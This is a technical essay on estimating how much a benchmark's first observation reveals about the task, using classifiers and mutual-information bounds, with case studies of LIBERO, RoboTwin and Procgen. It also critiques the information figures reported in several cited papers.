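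For a continuous θ, such as a goal position, the network outputs a probability density instead of a list of probabilities. Suppose the goal is equally likely to be anywhere on a line 1 metre long, and the network predicts its position with a bell curve that has a standard deviation of 5 cm. If its root-mean-square error is also 5 cm, the frame carries at least 2.27 bits about the goal, enough to narrow the line down to a stretch of about 21 cm. If the frame leaves two separate places possible, a single bell curve is a bad model and the bound will underestimate the information. *Optimal experimental design* (2024), a review, notes that bounds of this kind can reach the true information if the class of densities is rich enough.

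The alternative is to cut the line into bins and train an ordinary classifier. Bins can lose information but can't add any. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that the information between two continuous variables is the highest value that binning them can approach. Bins also keep the information finite when the frame fixes the goal exactly. Without them, I(θ;o0) is infinite in that case, and the estimate keeps growing as the network becomes more precise. If the robot's gripper only needs to be within 1 cm of the goal, bins about 1 cm wide are precise enough.

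### Splits, controls and error bars

The test set can contain new resets of the training levels, or only levels the classifier hasn't seen. Suppose a generator has made 200 levels, each with its own wall layout and a randomly chosen rewarded button. If the designer splits the data by reset, the classifier can memorize the 200 layouts and predict the button every time, so the estimate will be close to 2 bits. If the designer splits by level, the test layouts are new and the estimate will be zero or slightly negative.

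Both estimates are correct, but they describe different benchmarks. When agents are trained and scored on the same 200 levels, their first frames do identify the task, but a memorised layout doesn't help on new levels. The classifier's split should therefore match how the benchmark separates training from evaluation. Reporting both takes little extra work, and the difference between them shows how much of the information is specific to particular levels.

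A shuffled-label control detects many mistakes. The designer randomly reassigns the labels among the frames, repeats the whole procedure, and should get an estimate of zero or slightly less. McAllester and Stratos ran this control on text, with an estimator that also relies on log loss. They estimated about 120 bits of shared information between related news articles, and −2.4 bits after shuffling the pairs. A clearly positive estimate on shuffled labels means there is a mistake, such as using an incorrect H(θ) or choosing the classifier by its test score.

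The opposite control is to add a cue of known strength to frames that carry no other information about θ. If the cue is a coloured dot that indicates the right button 70% of the time and a random wrong button otherwise, the procedure should find 0.643 bits. If it finds nothing, its result on the original frames can't be trusted.

The estimate also needs an interval. McAllester and Stratos give one that holds for any distribution, provided the log loss can't exceed some maximum F. With N independent test frames, the true loss lies within

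± F √(ln(2/δ) / (2N))

of the measured loss with probability at least 1 − δ. Mixing the classifier's output with 1% of a uniform guess ensures that no button gets less than 0.0025, which caps the loss at 8.64 bits. With 10,000 test frames, the 95% interval is then ±0.12 bits, so an estimate of 0.643 guarantees about 0.52. The usual interval based on the standard error is only ±0.025 bits, but it is an approximation. Frames from the same level aren't independent of each other, so after a split by level the interval should come from resampling whole levels. Ten thousand frames from 20 levels are closer to 20 observations than to 10,000.

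### The known limits of estimators, and which ones ease

Much of the theory on estimating mutual information is more pessimistic than this. It mostly deals with two complicated variables with unknown distributions, such as a pair of images.

The most general limit is the main theorem of McAllester and Stratos. Suppose a method computes a number from N samples that, for every distribution, is below the true information with probability at least 0.99. Then, if N is at least 50, for every distribution that number is at most 2 ln N + 5 nats with probability at least 0.96. For 10,000 samples, the limit is 23.4 nats, or about 34 bits. This limit exists because I(θ;o0) can't exceed the entropy H(θ), so proving that the information is large would also prove that the entropy is large. Samples aren't enough to prove that, because if no value turns up twice in N draws, the variable may have infinitely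 many values or just some multiple of N².

This limit eases when H(θ) is known. A designer who set the distribution of θ only has to estimate the log loss from samples, and the error of that estimate shrinks like 1/√N. For a benchmark with 50 tasks, the ceiling of 34 bits wouldn't matter anyway. McAllester and Stratos recommend estimating both entropies by log loss and subtracting. The result isn't guaranteed to be a lower or an upper bound, because overestimating H(θ) raises it. Using the exact value of H(θ) restores the lower-bound guarantee.

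Other limits apply to particular estimators. InfoNCE, a popular one, trains a network to pick out the frame that belongs to a given task from a batch of K frames. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) proves that this gives a lower bound on the information, and that the bound can't exceed log K. With 128 frames in a batch, the estimate can't exceed 7 bits.

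MINE and NWJ, two other estimators, train a network to score matching pairs of frame and task higher than mismatched ones. Their information estimates depend on the average of the exponentiated scores over mismatched pairs, which a few rare pairs can dominate. Poole and colleagues point out that MINE's finite-sample estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that even with perfect scores, the variance of NWJ is at least (e^I − 1)/n, where I is the true information in nats and n is the number of mismatched pairs. The same limit holds for MINE as n becomes large. For a standard error of 0.1 nats, the wallpaper tasks, whose first frame reveals 10 bits, would need about 100,000 mismatched pairs, and tasks whose first frame reveals 20 bits would need about 100 million.

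A classifier that gives every task a probability avoids both problems. Its probabilities add up to 1 for each frame, so it needs no average over mismatched pairs, and its estimate can reach H(θ) whatever the batch size. Song and Ermon note that this estimate is properly normalised for any classifier, as long as the distribution of θ is known. Poole and colleagues observe that even when H(θ) is unknown, the log loss can show which of two versions of the first frame allows better predictions. That would be enough to check whether a new camera angle helps a given classifier.

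Even when H(θ) is known, someone still has to train a good classifier. If the 4,096 wallpaper tasks had nothing in common, 100 training frames for each would come to about 410,000. Here, predicting the wallpaper and the button separately would take far fewer frames. All of these estimates are also lower bounds. Poole and colleagues give upper bounds too, but these require the probability of each frame given the task, p(o0|θ), which has to come from the generator rather than from samples.

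### Recent tests on images

*Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (Foresti, Franzese and colleagues, 2026) compared seven estimators and found that none was best in every case. One test paired images of handwritten digits so that the two images shared a known amount of information about the digit. When the true value was 2.3 nats, the entropy of ten equally likely digits, MINE was off by 0.40 nats, a more recent method based on diffusion models by 0.51, and NWJ by 1.36. InfoNCE and the two methods based on distances between neighbouring data points didn't finish within the time limit.

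They also made a continuous version, in which the shared information was about brightness. MINE's error was 0.08 nats when the true mutual information was 1 nat, and rose to 2.30 nats when it was 5.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the estimators that learn by telling matched from mismatched pairs failed completely on the raw pixels. When a trained network first compressed each photograph to 16 numbers, MINE, NWJ and one of the two neighbour methods were off by at most 0.03 nats. The other neighbour method's error equalled the true value at every level, as if it had returned zero each time. An estimate of zero from such a method is therefore not evidence that the information is absent.

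Features computed from the first frame o0 can't contain more information about θ than o0 does, so a classifier trained on them still gives a valid lower bound on the information in o0. A designer should therefore try features from a large pre-trained vision network as well as raw pixels, and keep whichever gives the lower validation loss.

Two other recent papers report better results, though in both cases the developers tested their own method. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) adds confidence intervals and internal consistency checks to InfoNCE. Its tests include noisy digits that share exactly one label, or about 3.3 bits, and the modified version matches or beats plain InfoNCE on a standard set of 40 problems. *Discrete Bridges for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) introduces a method for discrete data and a test on black-and-white images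 of rectangles, and reports accurate estimates where competing methods fail.

Most designers don't need these estimators. In the digit and photograph tests, the two images share nothing except their class, so the problem is classification, and a designer who has the labels can solve it directly. A general estimator is useful when θ is too complicated to list or model, such as the floor plan of a whole building.

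### When the classifier fails

If the lower end of the interval is above zero, the first frame carries information about θ, whatever the classifier's flaws. If the estimate is zero, the frame may carry no information, or the classifier may have missed it because the network was too small, there was too little training data, or no practical classifier could find the cue.

Here is an extreme case. The lamp is off, but the camera image contains faint noise. At each reset, the environment draws a random number, computes a keyed hash of that number together with θ, and writes the number and the hash into the noise. A keyed hash turns a message and a secret key into a string of bits that looks random to anyone without the key. The key is a constant in the environment's code. Somebody who has it can compute the hash for each of the four buttons and see which one matches the noise. The first frame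 therefore identifies the task, and I(θ;o0) is 2 bits, leaving aside the tiny chance that two hashes coincide. But unless a classifier can break the hash, its estimate will be zero however many frames it trains on. (The random number is essential. A hash of θ alone would produce only four noise patterns, and any classifier could memorise those.)

More data can't settle the matter, because noisy frames practically never repeat. For example, two environments could have the same frames. In the first, θ is independent of the frame. In the second, a fixed random table assigns a button to every possible frame, so the frame determines θ. Until a frame repeats, data from the two environments look exactly alike. With 2⁶⁴ equally likely noise patterns, a repeat becomes likely only after about five billion resets.

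McAllester and Stratos compare lower bounds on entropy to "proofs of the non-existence of superintelligence", because someone might always find a model that predicts the data much more accurately. An upper bound on I(θ;o0) requires a lower bound on H(θ|o0), which a classifier's failure can't provide.

### Information that an agent can use

Strictly speaking, the first frame determines the task in many procedurally generated benchmarks, as it does in the hash example. These benchmarks draw everything from one seed, including the task, the wall layout and the colours. If there are 2³² seeds and the first frame shows enough random detail to tell them apart, the frame identifies the seed and the seed fixes θ. I(θ;o0) then equals H(θ), even if the designer never put a cue in the scene.

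Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a measure that avoids this. They start from a similar puzzle, in which an encrypted message has high mutual information with the sender's plans but is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. Their solution is to fix a class V of predictors, such as all networks of a certain size. The V-entropy of θ given o0 is the lowest average log loss that any member of V can achieve:

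H_V(θ|o0) = inf over f in V of E[−log f(θ|o0)].

H_V(θ) is the same quantity for predictors that receive no frame. The usable information, or V-information, is the difference:

I_V(o0→θ) = H_V(θ) − H_V(θ|o0).

The class V must satisfy a condition called optional ignorance, which means that a predictor may always ignore the frame. This ensures that V-information can't be negative. If V contains every possible predictor, V-information equals ordinary mutual information. If V is more limited, processing the data can increase V-information, though it never increases mutual information. For example, decrypting a message makes more of its information usable, and turning pixels into good features does the same for a frame.

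If V includes a predictor that always outputs the true task frequencies, H_V(θ) equals H(θ), and the quantities line up:

H(θ) − log loss ≤ I_V(o0→θ) ≤ I(θ;o0),

where the log loss is the average over new frames for any classifier in V. The first gap is due to imperfect training, and the second to the limits of the class. For the hashed frame, I_V is practically zero if V contains only networks that can't break the hash, and 2 bits if V contains a program with the key.

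Xu and colleagues prove that if V is simple enough, an estimate of V-information from samples is within a known margin of the true value, which gives an upper bound as well as a lower one. For one class of linear predictors, with inputs and outputs of length at most 1, their formula gives a margin of about 0.32 nats for 10,000 samples, with probability at least 0.9. A designer could therefore show that no predictor in that class gets much information about the task from the first frame. For a large neural network, though, the margin is usually too wide to be useful, and the theorem assumes that training finds the best predictor in the class.

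The information can also be estimated for a single frame. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) restates the framework and notes that this pointwise value is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input. For the lamp with q = 0.7, the value is 1.49 bits if the lamp is right and −1.32 bits if it is wrong, which averages to 0.643 bits. Sorting the test frames by this value is a good way to find the cue, because the classifier recognised the task most clearly in the frames with the highest values.

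The button game suggests that usable information is the right measure for judging a benchmark when the claim is about one kind of agent.

An observer who has the key to the hashed frame gains nothing from interaction, but an agent that can't break the hash has to learn by pressing buttons, just as it would with a useless lamp.

However, the class should include everything the agent could compute from the frame, with the same image resolution and any pre-trained components the agent uses. The amount of training also matters, because a classifier that fails after 10,000 resets proves little about an agent that trains for 100 million episodes, even if their networks are identical. The classifier does have the advantage of getting the correct label for every frame, while the agent learns only from its rewards.

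The class of predictors can also grow, because a benchmark may stay in use for years while the networks trained on it get larger. An agent that can read files and run code might also find the hash key, or run the generator through all 2³² seeds until one reproduces the frame. The first frame would then reveal the task to that agent, even though no image classifier would have detected the leak. Usable information can therefore support the claim that a particular agent had to interact to identify the task, but not that every future agent will have to.

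## How much does the opening scene reveal in robot manipulation benchmarks?

Some of the most direct measurements of what an opening scene reveals about a task come from robot manipulation. Many systems there are vision-language-action (VLA) models, neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements for a robot arm. They usually learn by imitating recorded demonstrations rather than from rewards.

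The first observation o0 consists of an image v and an instruction ℓ. The instruction specifies the task, so o0 reveals θ completely, as the designer intends. The problem arises when the image alone reveals θ. If a cabinet appears only in demonstrations of opening it, a robot can open it without reading the instruction, so its success is no evidence that it follows instructions.

The conditional entropy H(ℓ|v) measures how uncertain the instruction ℓ remains once the image v is known. It is zero if each scene appears with only one instruction. If ten equally likely instructions share one scene, it is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, or 2.30 nats. As long as each task has only one wording, ℓ can be used in place of the task θ.

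### What a policy loses by ignoring the instruction

Let a be the demonstrator's action when the camera shows v. The information that the instruction adds about this action, beyond what the image provides, is I(a;ℓ|v). There are two ways to write it:

I(a;ℓ|v) = H(ℓ|v) − H(ℓ|a,v) = H(a|v) − H(a|v,ℓ).

H(ℓ|a,v) can't be negative, because ℓ is one of a finite list of sentences. The first expression therefore gives

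I(a;ℓ|v) ≤ H(ℓ|v).

In the second expression, H(a|v,ℓ) is the lowest log loss any policy can reach when it predicts the demonstrator's actions from the image and the instruction, and H(a|v) is the lowest it can reach from the image alone. Ignoring the instruction thus raises this minimum loss by at most H(ℓ|v) per action, and by nothing if the scene always determines the instruction.

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu et al., 2026) and *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify* (Xu, Zhu et al., 2025) both use this inequality to explain why VLA models neglect their instructions. The explanation is plausible, but the inequality proves less than it may seem to.

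H(ℓ|v) is only an upper limit on how much language can contribute. If half the demonstrations of a task say "lift the cup" and the other half "pick up the mug", H(ℓ|v) is 1 bit, although the wording makes no difference to what the robot should do. When H(ℓ|v) is low, training on the demonstrations does little to teach a policy to use the instruction, but a model that learned to understand sentences in earlier training may still use it.

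The inequality also averages over frames, while benchmark scores count completed tasks. Suppose ten equally likely tasks share a scene, each demonstration has 100 frames, and the arm's position reveals the task in all but the first five. H(ℓ|v) then averages 0.05 × log₂ 10 ≈ 0.17 bits, so a policy that ignores the instruction can imitate the demonstrations almost perfectly on average. But it has to guess the task at the start, and will guess wrong in nine episodes out of ten.

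### Predicting the instruction from a frame

Xu and colleagues estimated H(ℓ|v) for two sets of simulated demonstrations by training a classifier to predict the instruction from one camera frame. The first set came from LIBERO, a widely used benchmark. They appear to have used only its Object suite, which has ten tasks in which the arm puts a named item into a basket. The second was their own set of 10,000 demonstrations, in which the arm picks up one of four objects and places it on a plate or in a bowl.

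They report that the conditional entropy of the instruction given a frame is 1.6 × 10⁻⁹ for LIBERO, which has 10 instructions, and 7.2 × 10⁻² for their own demonstrations, which have 75. They don't give a unit, but if the 75 instructions are equally common, their entropy is 6.23 bits or 4.32 nats, so in either unit less than 2% of it remains once the frame is known.

Xu and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the second figure that a policy has to use language on their own dataset. That conclusion is probably right, but the figure doesn't support it. Each scene contains four objects drawn from a set of 25, and the robot has to pick up a random one of the four. If the choice doesn't depend on the layout, the first frame leaves at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits of uncertainty about the task, which is more than 25 times the reported value if that value is in bits.

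The most likely reason for the gap is that the classifier saw a random frame from each demonstration, not the first one. Later frames show the gripper approaching the target or already carrying it. If the target were unclear in only the first 4% of frames, the average would be 0.08 bits, close to the reported figure. Memorisation is another possible reason, since the demonstrations cover only 500 scenarios and Xu and colleagues mention no held-out frames for this test. Either way, the figure overstates how much a robot's observations reveal about the target before it moves. The behaviour of π0, a large VLA model, is consistent with this. It succeeded in only 26% of episodes on this benchmark, even with familiar objects, and often reached for the wrong object.

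The near-zero figure for LIBERO is easier to believe, because each task in the Object suite has its own set of items. But the suite has about 500 demonstrations, too few to support such a precise figure. A classifier that made no mistakes on 500 independent test demonstrations could still have a true error rate of 0.6%, which would allow an H(ℓ|v) of up to about 0.07 bits.

### Training without the instruction

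Researchers can also train a policy without the instruction and measure its success rate. Lian and colleagues did this with a VLA model built on the 4-billion-parameter vision-language model Qwen3-VL. They trained one version on images and instructions and another on images alone, then tested both on four LIBERO suites, with 500 episodes per suite.

The task files largely predict the result. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) counts how many scenes each suite uses for its ten tasks. The third column of the table below gives the highest share of tasks identifiable from the first image, assuming that tasks in the same scene look alike at the start unless their objects start in different places.

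| LIBERO suite | Scenes for 10 tasks | Best possible guess from the image | Success without instructions | Success with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 1 | 10% | 9.8% | 97.4% |
| Spatial | 1, with different starting positions | 100% | 90.2% | 97.8% |
| Object | 10 | 100% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
| Long | 9 | 90% | 86.0% | 92.0% |

In the Goal suite, the same tabletop scene is used for ten different goals, such as turning on the stove or putting a bowl on it. A policy without instructions can do no better than guess the goal. Its success rate of 9.8% is consistent with the 10% expected from guessing, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points over 500 episodes.

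The Spatial suite also has ten tasks and one scene, yet the policy without instructions succeeds in 90.2% of episodes. In every task, the robot must put one of two identical bowls on a plate, and the instruction specifies which one. But the objects start in different positions in each task, so a policy trained on the ten layouts can infer the right bowl from the image. Measuring how much an image reveals about the task therefore requires comparing the starting layouts as well as counting the tasks per scene.

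The Long suite has ten tasks in nine scenes, so exactly two tasks share a scene. If those two look alike at the start, H(ℓ|v) is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits out of 3.32, and a policy that ignores the instruction should fail one of them. The observed loss of 6 points roughly matches this.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* with a much smaller model of 48.9 million parameters. Without language, its success rate fell from 95.8% to 9.2% on Goal, and by at most 11.2 points on each of the other suites. They also trained a small classifier inside the policy to identify the task and tested it on the first frame of each evaluation episode. In the version without language, the classifier was right in 8.6% of Goal episodes, again about chance level.

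This measurement avoids the problem with random frames because the arm has not moved yet. The classifier may also use the robot's joint positions, but those are part of the first observation.

Chen and colleagues ran the same test on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark with 50 tasks for a two-armed robot. One setting has clean scenes, and the other randomises textures, lighting and table clutter. Without the instruction, the classifier named the task correctly in 99.96% of clean episodes and 99.92% of randomised ones. By Fano's inequality, 99.92% accuracy on 50 equally common tasks means the first observation without the instruction supplies at least 5.63 of the 5.64 bits needed to identify the task. The randomisation changes how the scenes look, but the objects in them still depend on the task.

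Removing the instruction even raised the success rate on RoboTwin 2.0, from 75.8% to 78.5% in clean scenes and from 73.4% to 76.1% in randomised ones. With 5,000 episodes per setting, the difference is too large to come from chance variation among the test episodes. But each figure comes from a single training run, and two runs of the same model might differ by as much.

The result was less clear on RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen benchmark. Across its 24 tabletop tasks, the vision-only policy of Lian and colleagues succeeded in 44.7% of episodes and the version with language in 47.8%. With 1,200 episodes per policy, the gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Lian and colleagues conclude that the model can succeed without the instruction, which is fair for the average, but the results vary a lot between tasks. The vision-only policy did better at moving a bottle into a cabinet and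 closing it, succeeding in 70% of episodes against 46% for the version with language. It did worse in the four tasks that start with an object on a plate, averaging 42.0% against 58.5%, so the instruction may well matter in those tasks.

Both RoboCasa policies also fail more than half the time, so identifying the task is not enough to complete it. In an extreme case on LIBERO-Goal, Chen and colleagues replaced the image encoder with a different pre-trained network and kept the instruction. The classifier identified every task correctly, but the policy completed only 37% of them. A low success rate can mean that the policy failed to identify the task, or that it identified the task but failed to carry it out, for example by dropping the bowl.

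How much an image reveals about the task can also depend on its source. Lian and colleagues trained a policy without instructions on two large collections of real robot demonstrations. Its training loss was 0.13, compared with 0.08 for the same type of model trained with instructions. They call these values comparable, though the first is about 60% higher. In SimplerEnv, a simulator with tasks such as putting a carrot on a plate, the policy without instructions succeeded in almost no episodes, while the one with instructions averaged 55.2%. Both policies went from real to simulated images, so that change alone can't explain the failure. The visual cues that indicated the task in the demonstrations apparently didn't carry over to the new scenes.

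### Swapping the instruction

Training a policy without language shows how well a policy can do from the image alone, but not how much an ordinary VLA model, which receives both image and instruction, relies on each. To test that, an experimenter can give the model an image and an instruction that indicate different tasks.

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, tested OpenVLA-OFT, a widely used vision-language-action (VLA) model, in 21,350 LIBERO episodes. They kept the starting state fixed, replaced the instruction with one for another task that was possible in the same scene, and checked which task the robot completed. They also degraded the instructions in steps, from the original sentence through paraphrases and missing words to gibberish and an empty string.

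On Goal, the robot completed the task in the new instruction in 97% of episodes. With gibberish or no text, the rate fell to 10–13%. In these cases, the robot carried out a default task, such as turning on the stove, and succeeded when that was the right one.

On Object, the same type of model completed the new task in at most 1% of episodes. In 97% to 100% of episodes it performed the scene's original task, even when the instruction clearly named another object in view. To rule out differences between separately trained policies as the cause, Xie and Alanwar also tested a single policy trained on all four suites. It completed the new task in 98% of episodes on Goal, where it needed the instruction to identify the task, and in none on Object, where the scene was enough.

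Xu and colleagues found similar results on LIBERO-Object. OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 (a newer version of π0) succeeded in 98% or 99% of the original episodes. When the instruction asked for a different object in the same scene, OpenVLA and π0 succeeded in 0% of episodes and π0.5 in 1%. BayesVLA, which Xu and colleagues designed to fix this problem, succeeded in 10%.

This looks like strong support for the explanation based on H(ℓ|v), but π0.5 complicates it. In Xie and Alanwar's experiment, π0.5 completed the new task in 28% of swapped Object episodes, the scene's original task in 30%, and neither in 42%. The scenes were just as revealing as before, yet this model hadn't stopped using the instruction. H(ℓ|v) is a property of the demonstrations, and two models trained on demonstrations with the same H(ℓ|v) can weigh the instruction quite differently. (The difference between 28% here and 1% in Xu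 and colleagues' test may come from the way each team trained π0.5 or chose the new instructions.)

Testing a policy with scrambled instructions can therefore understate how much the scene reveals. With unreadable instructions, π0.5 succeeded in only 62% to 72% of Object episodes. That result alone might suggest that the image doesn't identify the task in about a third of them. But the vision-only policy of Lian and colleagues, which had to learn the visual cues, reached 99.6% on the same suite. Success with scrambled instructions shows that the scene was enough, but failure is inconclusive because the policy may have relied on the instructions instead of learning the visual cues.

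Xie and Alanwar also created a leak on purpose by painting a coloured square in the corner of every main-camera image in the LIBERO-Goal demonstrations, with a different colour for each of the ten tasks. Each image then carried all 3.32 bits of the task's identity in a form any classifier could have decoded. They fine-tuned a base model on these demonstrations for 15,005 steps.

The model didn't learn the cue. When the square and the instruction disagreed, it followed the instruction in 92% of episodes, compared with 93% for a control model trained without squares. When the instruction was unreadable, it completed the task shown by the square in only 7% or 8% of episodes. Xie and Alanwar suggest that the model's earlier training already let it predict the actions from the sentence, so it didn't need the square. A model trained for longer, or one with no understanding of language, might well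 have learned the cue. The first frame revealed the task completely, yet the policy behaved almost as if it revealed nothing, so a behavioural test can badly underestimate a leak.

### A measured entropy above the ceiling

Lian and colleagues also tried to measure H(ℓ|v) on LIBERO-Goal by testing how well their trained models could predict the instruction from the image, over 40,000 samples. The ordinary model had an average log loss of 8.51 nats per token (a word or part of a word), and their own model, LangForce, had a loss of 9.47. They treat the higher loss as better. They interpret the ordinary model's lower loss as a sign that H(ℓ|v) has collapsed because the model has become overconfident about which task a scene implies.

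The Goal suite allows a simple check because its ten tasks share one scene. If the tasks are equally likely and look alike at the start, the true H(ℓ|v) for a first frame is ln 10 ≈ 2.30 nats for the whole instruction. Including later frames can only lower the average. An observer who knew the ten instructions and gave each a probability of one tenth would have a log loss of 2.30 nats.

Both models' losses are far above this ceiling, even per token. Over a four-token instruction, the ordinary model's loss adds up to about 34 nats and LangForce's to about 38. A log loss equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty for wrong probabilities, so at most 2.30 of the 34 nats can be real uncertainty about the task, and the rest is penalty. The models have become poor at predicting these sentences at all, perhaps because training on robot actions damaged their ability to produce text. The ordinary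 model's loss of 8.51 nats per token is equivalent to guessing among roughly 5,000 equally likely tokens at every step, which does not look like overconfidence about ten familiar instructions.

H(ℓ|v) is a property of the dataset, and training a model on the data doesn't change it, so the comparison can't show that it collapsed in one model and survived in the other. The ordinary model also still uses the instructions on this suite, since it succeeds in 97.4% of Goal episodes when given them, which would be impossible if it ignored them. LangForce may still be a better way to train a robot, because it reached 99.4% on Goal, and 66.5% on SimplerEnv against 55.2% for the ordinary model. The entropy estimate adds no evidence beyond these success rates.

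A more useful estimate would restrict the model to the ten possible instructions, rescale their probabilities to add up to 1, and use only first frames. A result near 2.30 nats would be consistent with a scene that contains no information about the instruction, while a much lower result on new episodes would show that the scene contains a previously unnoticed cue.

### The missing information is in the sentence

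LIBERO-Goal is the only suite here whose opening image does not reveal the task, and tests by three separate teams agree on this. The instruction supplies the missing 3.32 bits before the robot moves, so the full first observation identifies the task and the gain from interaction is zero. LIBERO-Goal is therefore not a good model for a benchmark that requires agents to find out their task by acting. The robot still has to watch what it is doing, for instance in case the bowl slips, but from this it learns about the state of the table, not which goal to pursue.

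Removing the instruction wouldn't make the suite a test of inference either. If the episode ended as soon as the robot reached the right goal, trying the goals in a fixed order would work as well as any adaptive policy, as in the room with four identical corners, except when the robot fumbled an attempt and had to repeat it. With enough time, this approach could also score well above the 10% that imitation-trained policies get by committing to one goal. Interaction would matter only if something the robot saw after acting helped it choose among the remaining goals.

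## Can an agent recognise a training level from one frame, and does that count?

A robot that succeeds on LIBERO-Object without reading its instruction has seen all ten scenes in training. It may have learned only which task goes with which scene, which would not help it in an eleventh scene. Many game benchmarks have the same structure on a larger scale. A generator makes a few hundred levels for training, and researchers test the agent on those levels, on new ones, or on both.

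o0 can identify every training level and still not predict θ on levels the agent has never seen.

### Level identity and task parameter

Take again the 200 levels with unique wall layouts and a randomly chosen rewarded button. If i is the level's index, I(i;o0) is log₂ 200 ≈ 7.64 bits, because the first frame always identifies the level. Within this set, the frame therefore determines all 2 bits of θ, but over all the levels the generator could make, I(θ;o0) is zero.

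Splitting the classifier's data by reset measures the first situation, and splitting by level measures the second. The number of training levels also matters, because 200 may be too few to learn a cue that holds on every level. The table shows what a good classifier would find if the frame contained something besides the layout.

| Also in the first frame | New resets of the 200 levels, bits | New levels after training on 200, bits | New levels after training on any number, bits |
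|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the button | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A lamp with q = 0.7 | 2 | about 0.64 | 0.643 |
| A hard-to-read map that always shows the right button | 2 | anything from 0 to 2 | 2 |

Recognising a training level from one frame counts fully as a leak if the benchmark scores agents on their training levels, because the agent then gains nothing from interaction. If the benchmark scores agents on new levels, recognition is not evidence of a leak.

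### Measuring recognition in Procgen

In *DRED*, Garcin, Doran and colleagues (2024) measure how well agents recognise the levels they trained on. They begin with a small grid world in which the agent sees only the squares next to it. In every level, a trail of blue tiles leads to the goal, and an agent that learns to follow the trail can solve new levels too. But the first view identifies each of the three training levels, so an agent can instead memorise a route for each. One of these levels has a shortcut quicker than the trail, so training favours memorising. A fourth level, which the agent meets only after training, has the same first view as the level with the shortcut. An agent that has memorised the routes sets off on the shortcut route there and is likely to fail.

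Garcin and colleagues measured this in Procgen, a set of 16 video games with generated levels. They trained agents on 200 levels per game with PPO, a standard RL algorithm. The agents had no memory, so each action depended on a single frame. Each agent's network turned the frame into a list of features, b, and used b both to choose an action and to predict the future return. The researchers then trained a linear classifier, which only computes weighted sums of the features, to identify the current level from b.

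The classifier identified the level correctly 49% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing. The test used new playthroughs of the same 200 levels, so the figure measures how well the classifier recognises those levels, not how well it predicts θ on new ones.

They also compared ways of choosing which training level to play next. One existing scheme favours levels where the agent predicts its return badly. Levels that look similar can lead to different returns, so the agent needs to recognise a level to predict its return near-perfectly. The scheme therefore spends less time on levels the agent already recognises. Another scheme favours levels that the classifier identifies poorly. In the table, a score of 100 is the average on new levels for agents trained on uniformly sampled levels.

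| How training picks levels | Classifier accuracy | Estimated information about the level, nats | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniformly | 49% | 3.31 | 153 | 100 |
| Favouring badly predicted returns | 35% | 2.61 | 170 | 130 |
| Favouring poorly recognised levels | 19% | 2.00 | 113 | 97 |

The last scheme reduced recognition the most and had the smallest drop in performance from training levels to new ones. The drop was small mainly because its agents played the training levels worse, and reducing recognition didn't make them better players.

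An earlier version of the study, *How the Level Sampling Process Impacts Zero-Shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, Guo and colleagues, 2023), reported similar averages of 49%, 34% and 23%. Results for individual games differed more between the two versions. In Maze, where the whole layout is visible, accuracy was above 80% under every scheme in the earlier version and between 64% and 70% in the later one.

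The 2024 paper doesn't give a unit for its information estimates, but they must be in nats. In the game Miner the classifier was 92% accurate, which by Fano's inequality requires at least 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits. The reported value of 4.81 meets that minimum only if it is in nats. The average of 3.31 nats is about 62% of the 5.30 nats needed to identify one level out of 200.

Garcin and colleagues call accuracy and information proportional, but their own results contradict this. In the game Heist, the scheme that favours poorly recognised levels cut accuracy from 78% to 38% but raised the information estimate from 3.68 to 4.08 nats. This is possible because the information estimate is based on log loss, which, unlike accuracy, penalises overconfidence.

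The 49% also comes from frames across whole playthroughs, not just first frames, and later frames depend on where the agent went. In Bigfish, a game where fish swim in and out of view, later frames of one level can look quite different from each other. A Procgen seed determines a level's design and the starting positions of its objects, so the opening frame should be the same at every reset. A simple lookup table could then identify every level whose opening frame is unique. The agent's own features could do better or worse than 49% on opening frames, but which is unknown.

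### An upper bound that is really a lower bound

Garcin and colleagues wanted to know how much the policy's actions depend on the level, which they write as I(L;π). They present their estimate as an upper bound on it. The agent computes its actions from the features, so the actions can't carry more information about the level than the features do:

I(L;π) ≤ I(L;b).

I(L;b) is indeed an upper bound on I(L;π), but the estimate of I(L;b) comes from a trained classifier, whose log loss gives only a lower bound on it. The estimate can therefore be above or below I(L;π). A linear classifier's estimate can be particularly far below I(L;b), because it misses any pattern that depends on combinations of features.

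The features can't contain more information about the level than the frame does, so an average frame from these playthroughs reveals at least 3.31 nats about which of the 200 levels it belongs to. The drop to 2.00 nats under the last scheme reflects changes in the agent's features and the places it visited, since the levels were the same.

### Does recognition explain the drop on new levels?

The generalisation gap is the average return on training levels minus the average return on new ones. Across all games and schemes, Garcin and colleagues found a correlation of 0.6 between the gap and the estimated information. Games with higher scores can have larger gaps for that reason alone, and the correlation was 0.5 after they adjusted for this. They report a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ for the link, but they appear to have calculated it as if every training run were independent, although all the runs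 come from 16 games.

Individual games show why the link is loose. These are the results for uniform sampling:

| Game | Classifier accuracy | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner | 92% | 12.6 | 9.3 |
| Heist | 78% | 8.0 | 2.9 |
| Bigfish | 67% | 10.5 | 4.2 |
| Bossfight | 60% | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Leaper | 12% | 4.4 | 4.5 |

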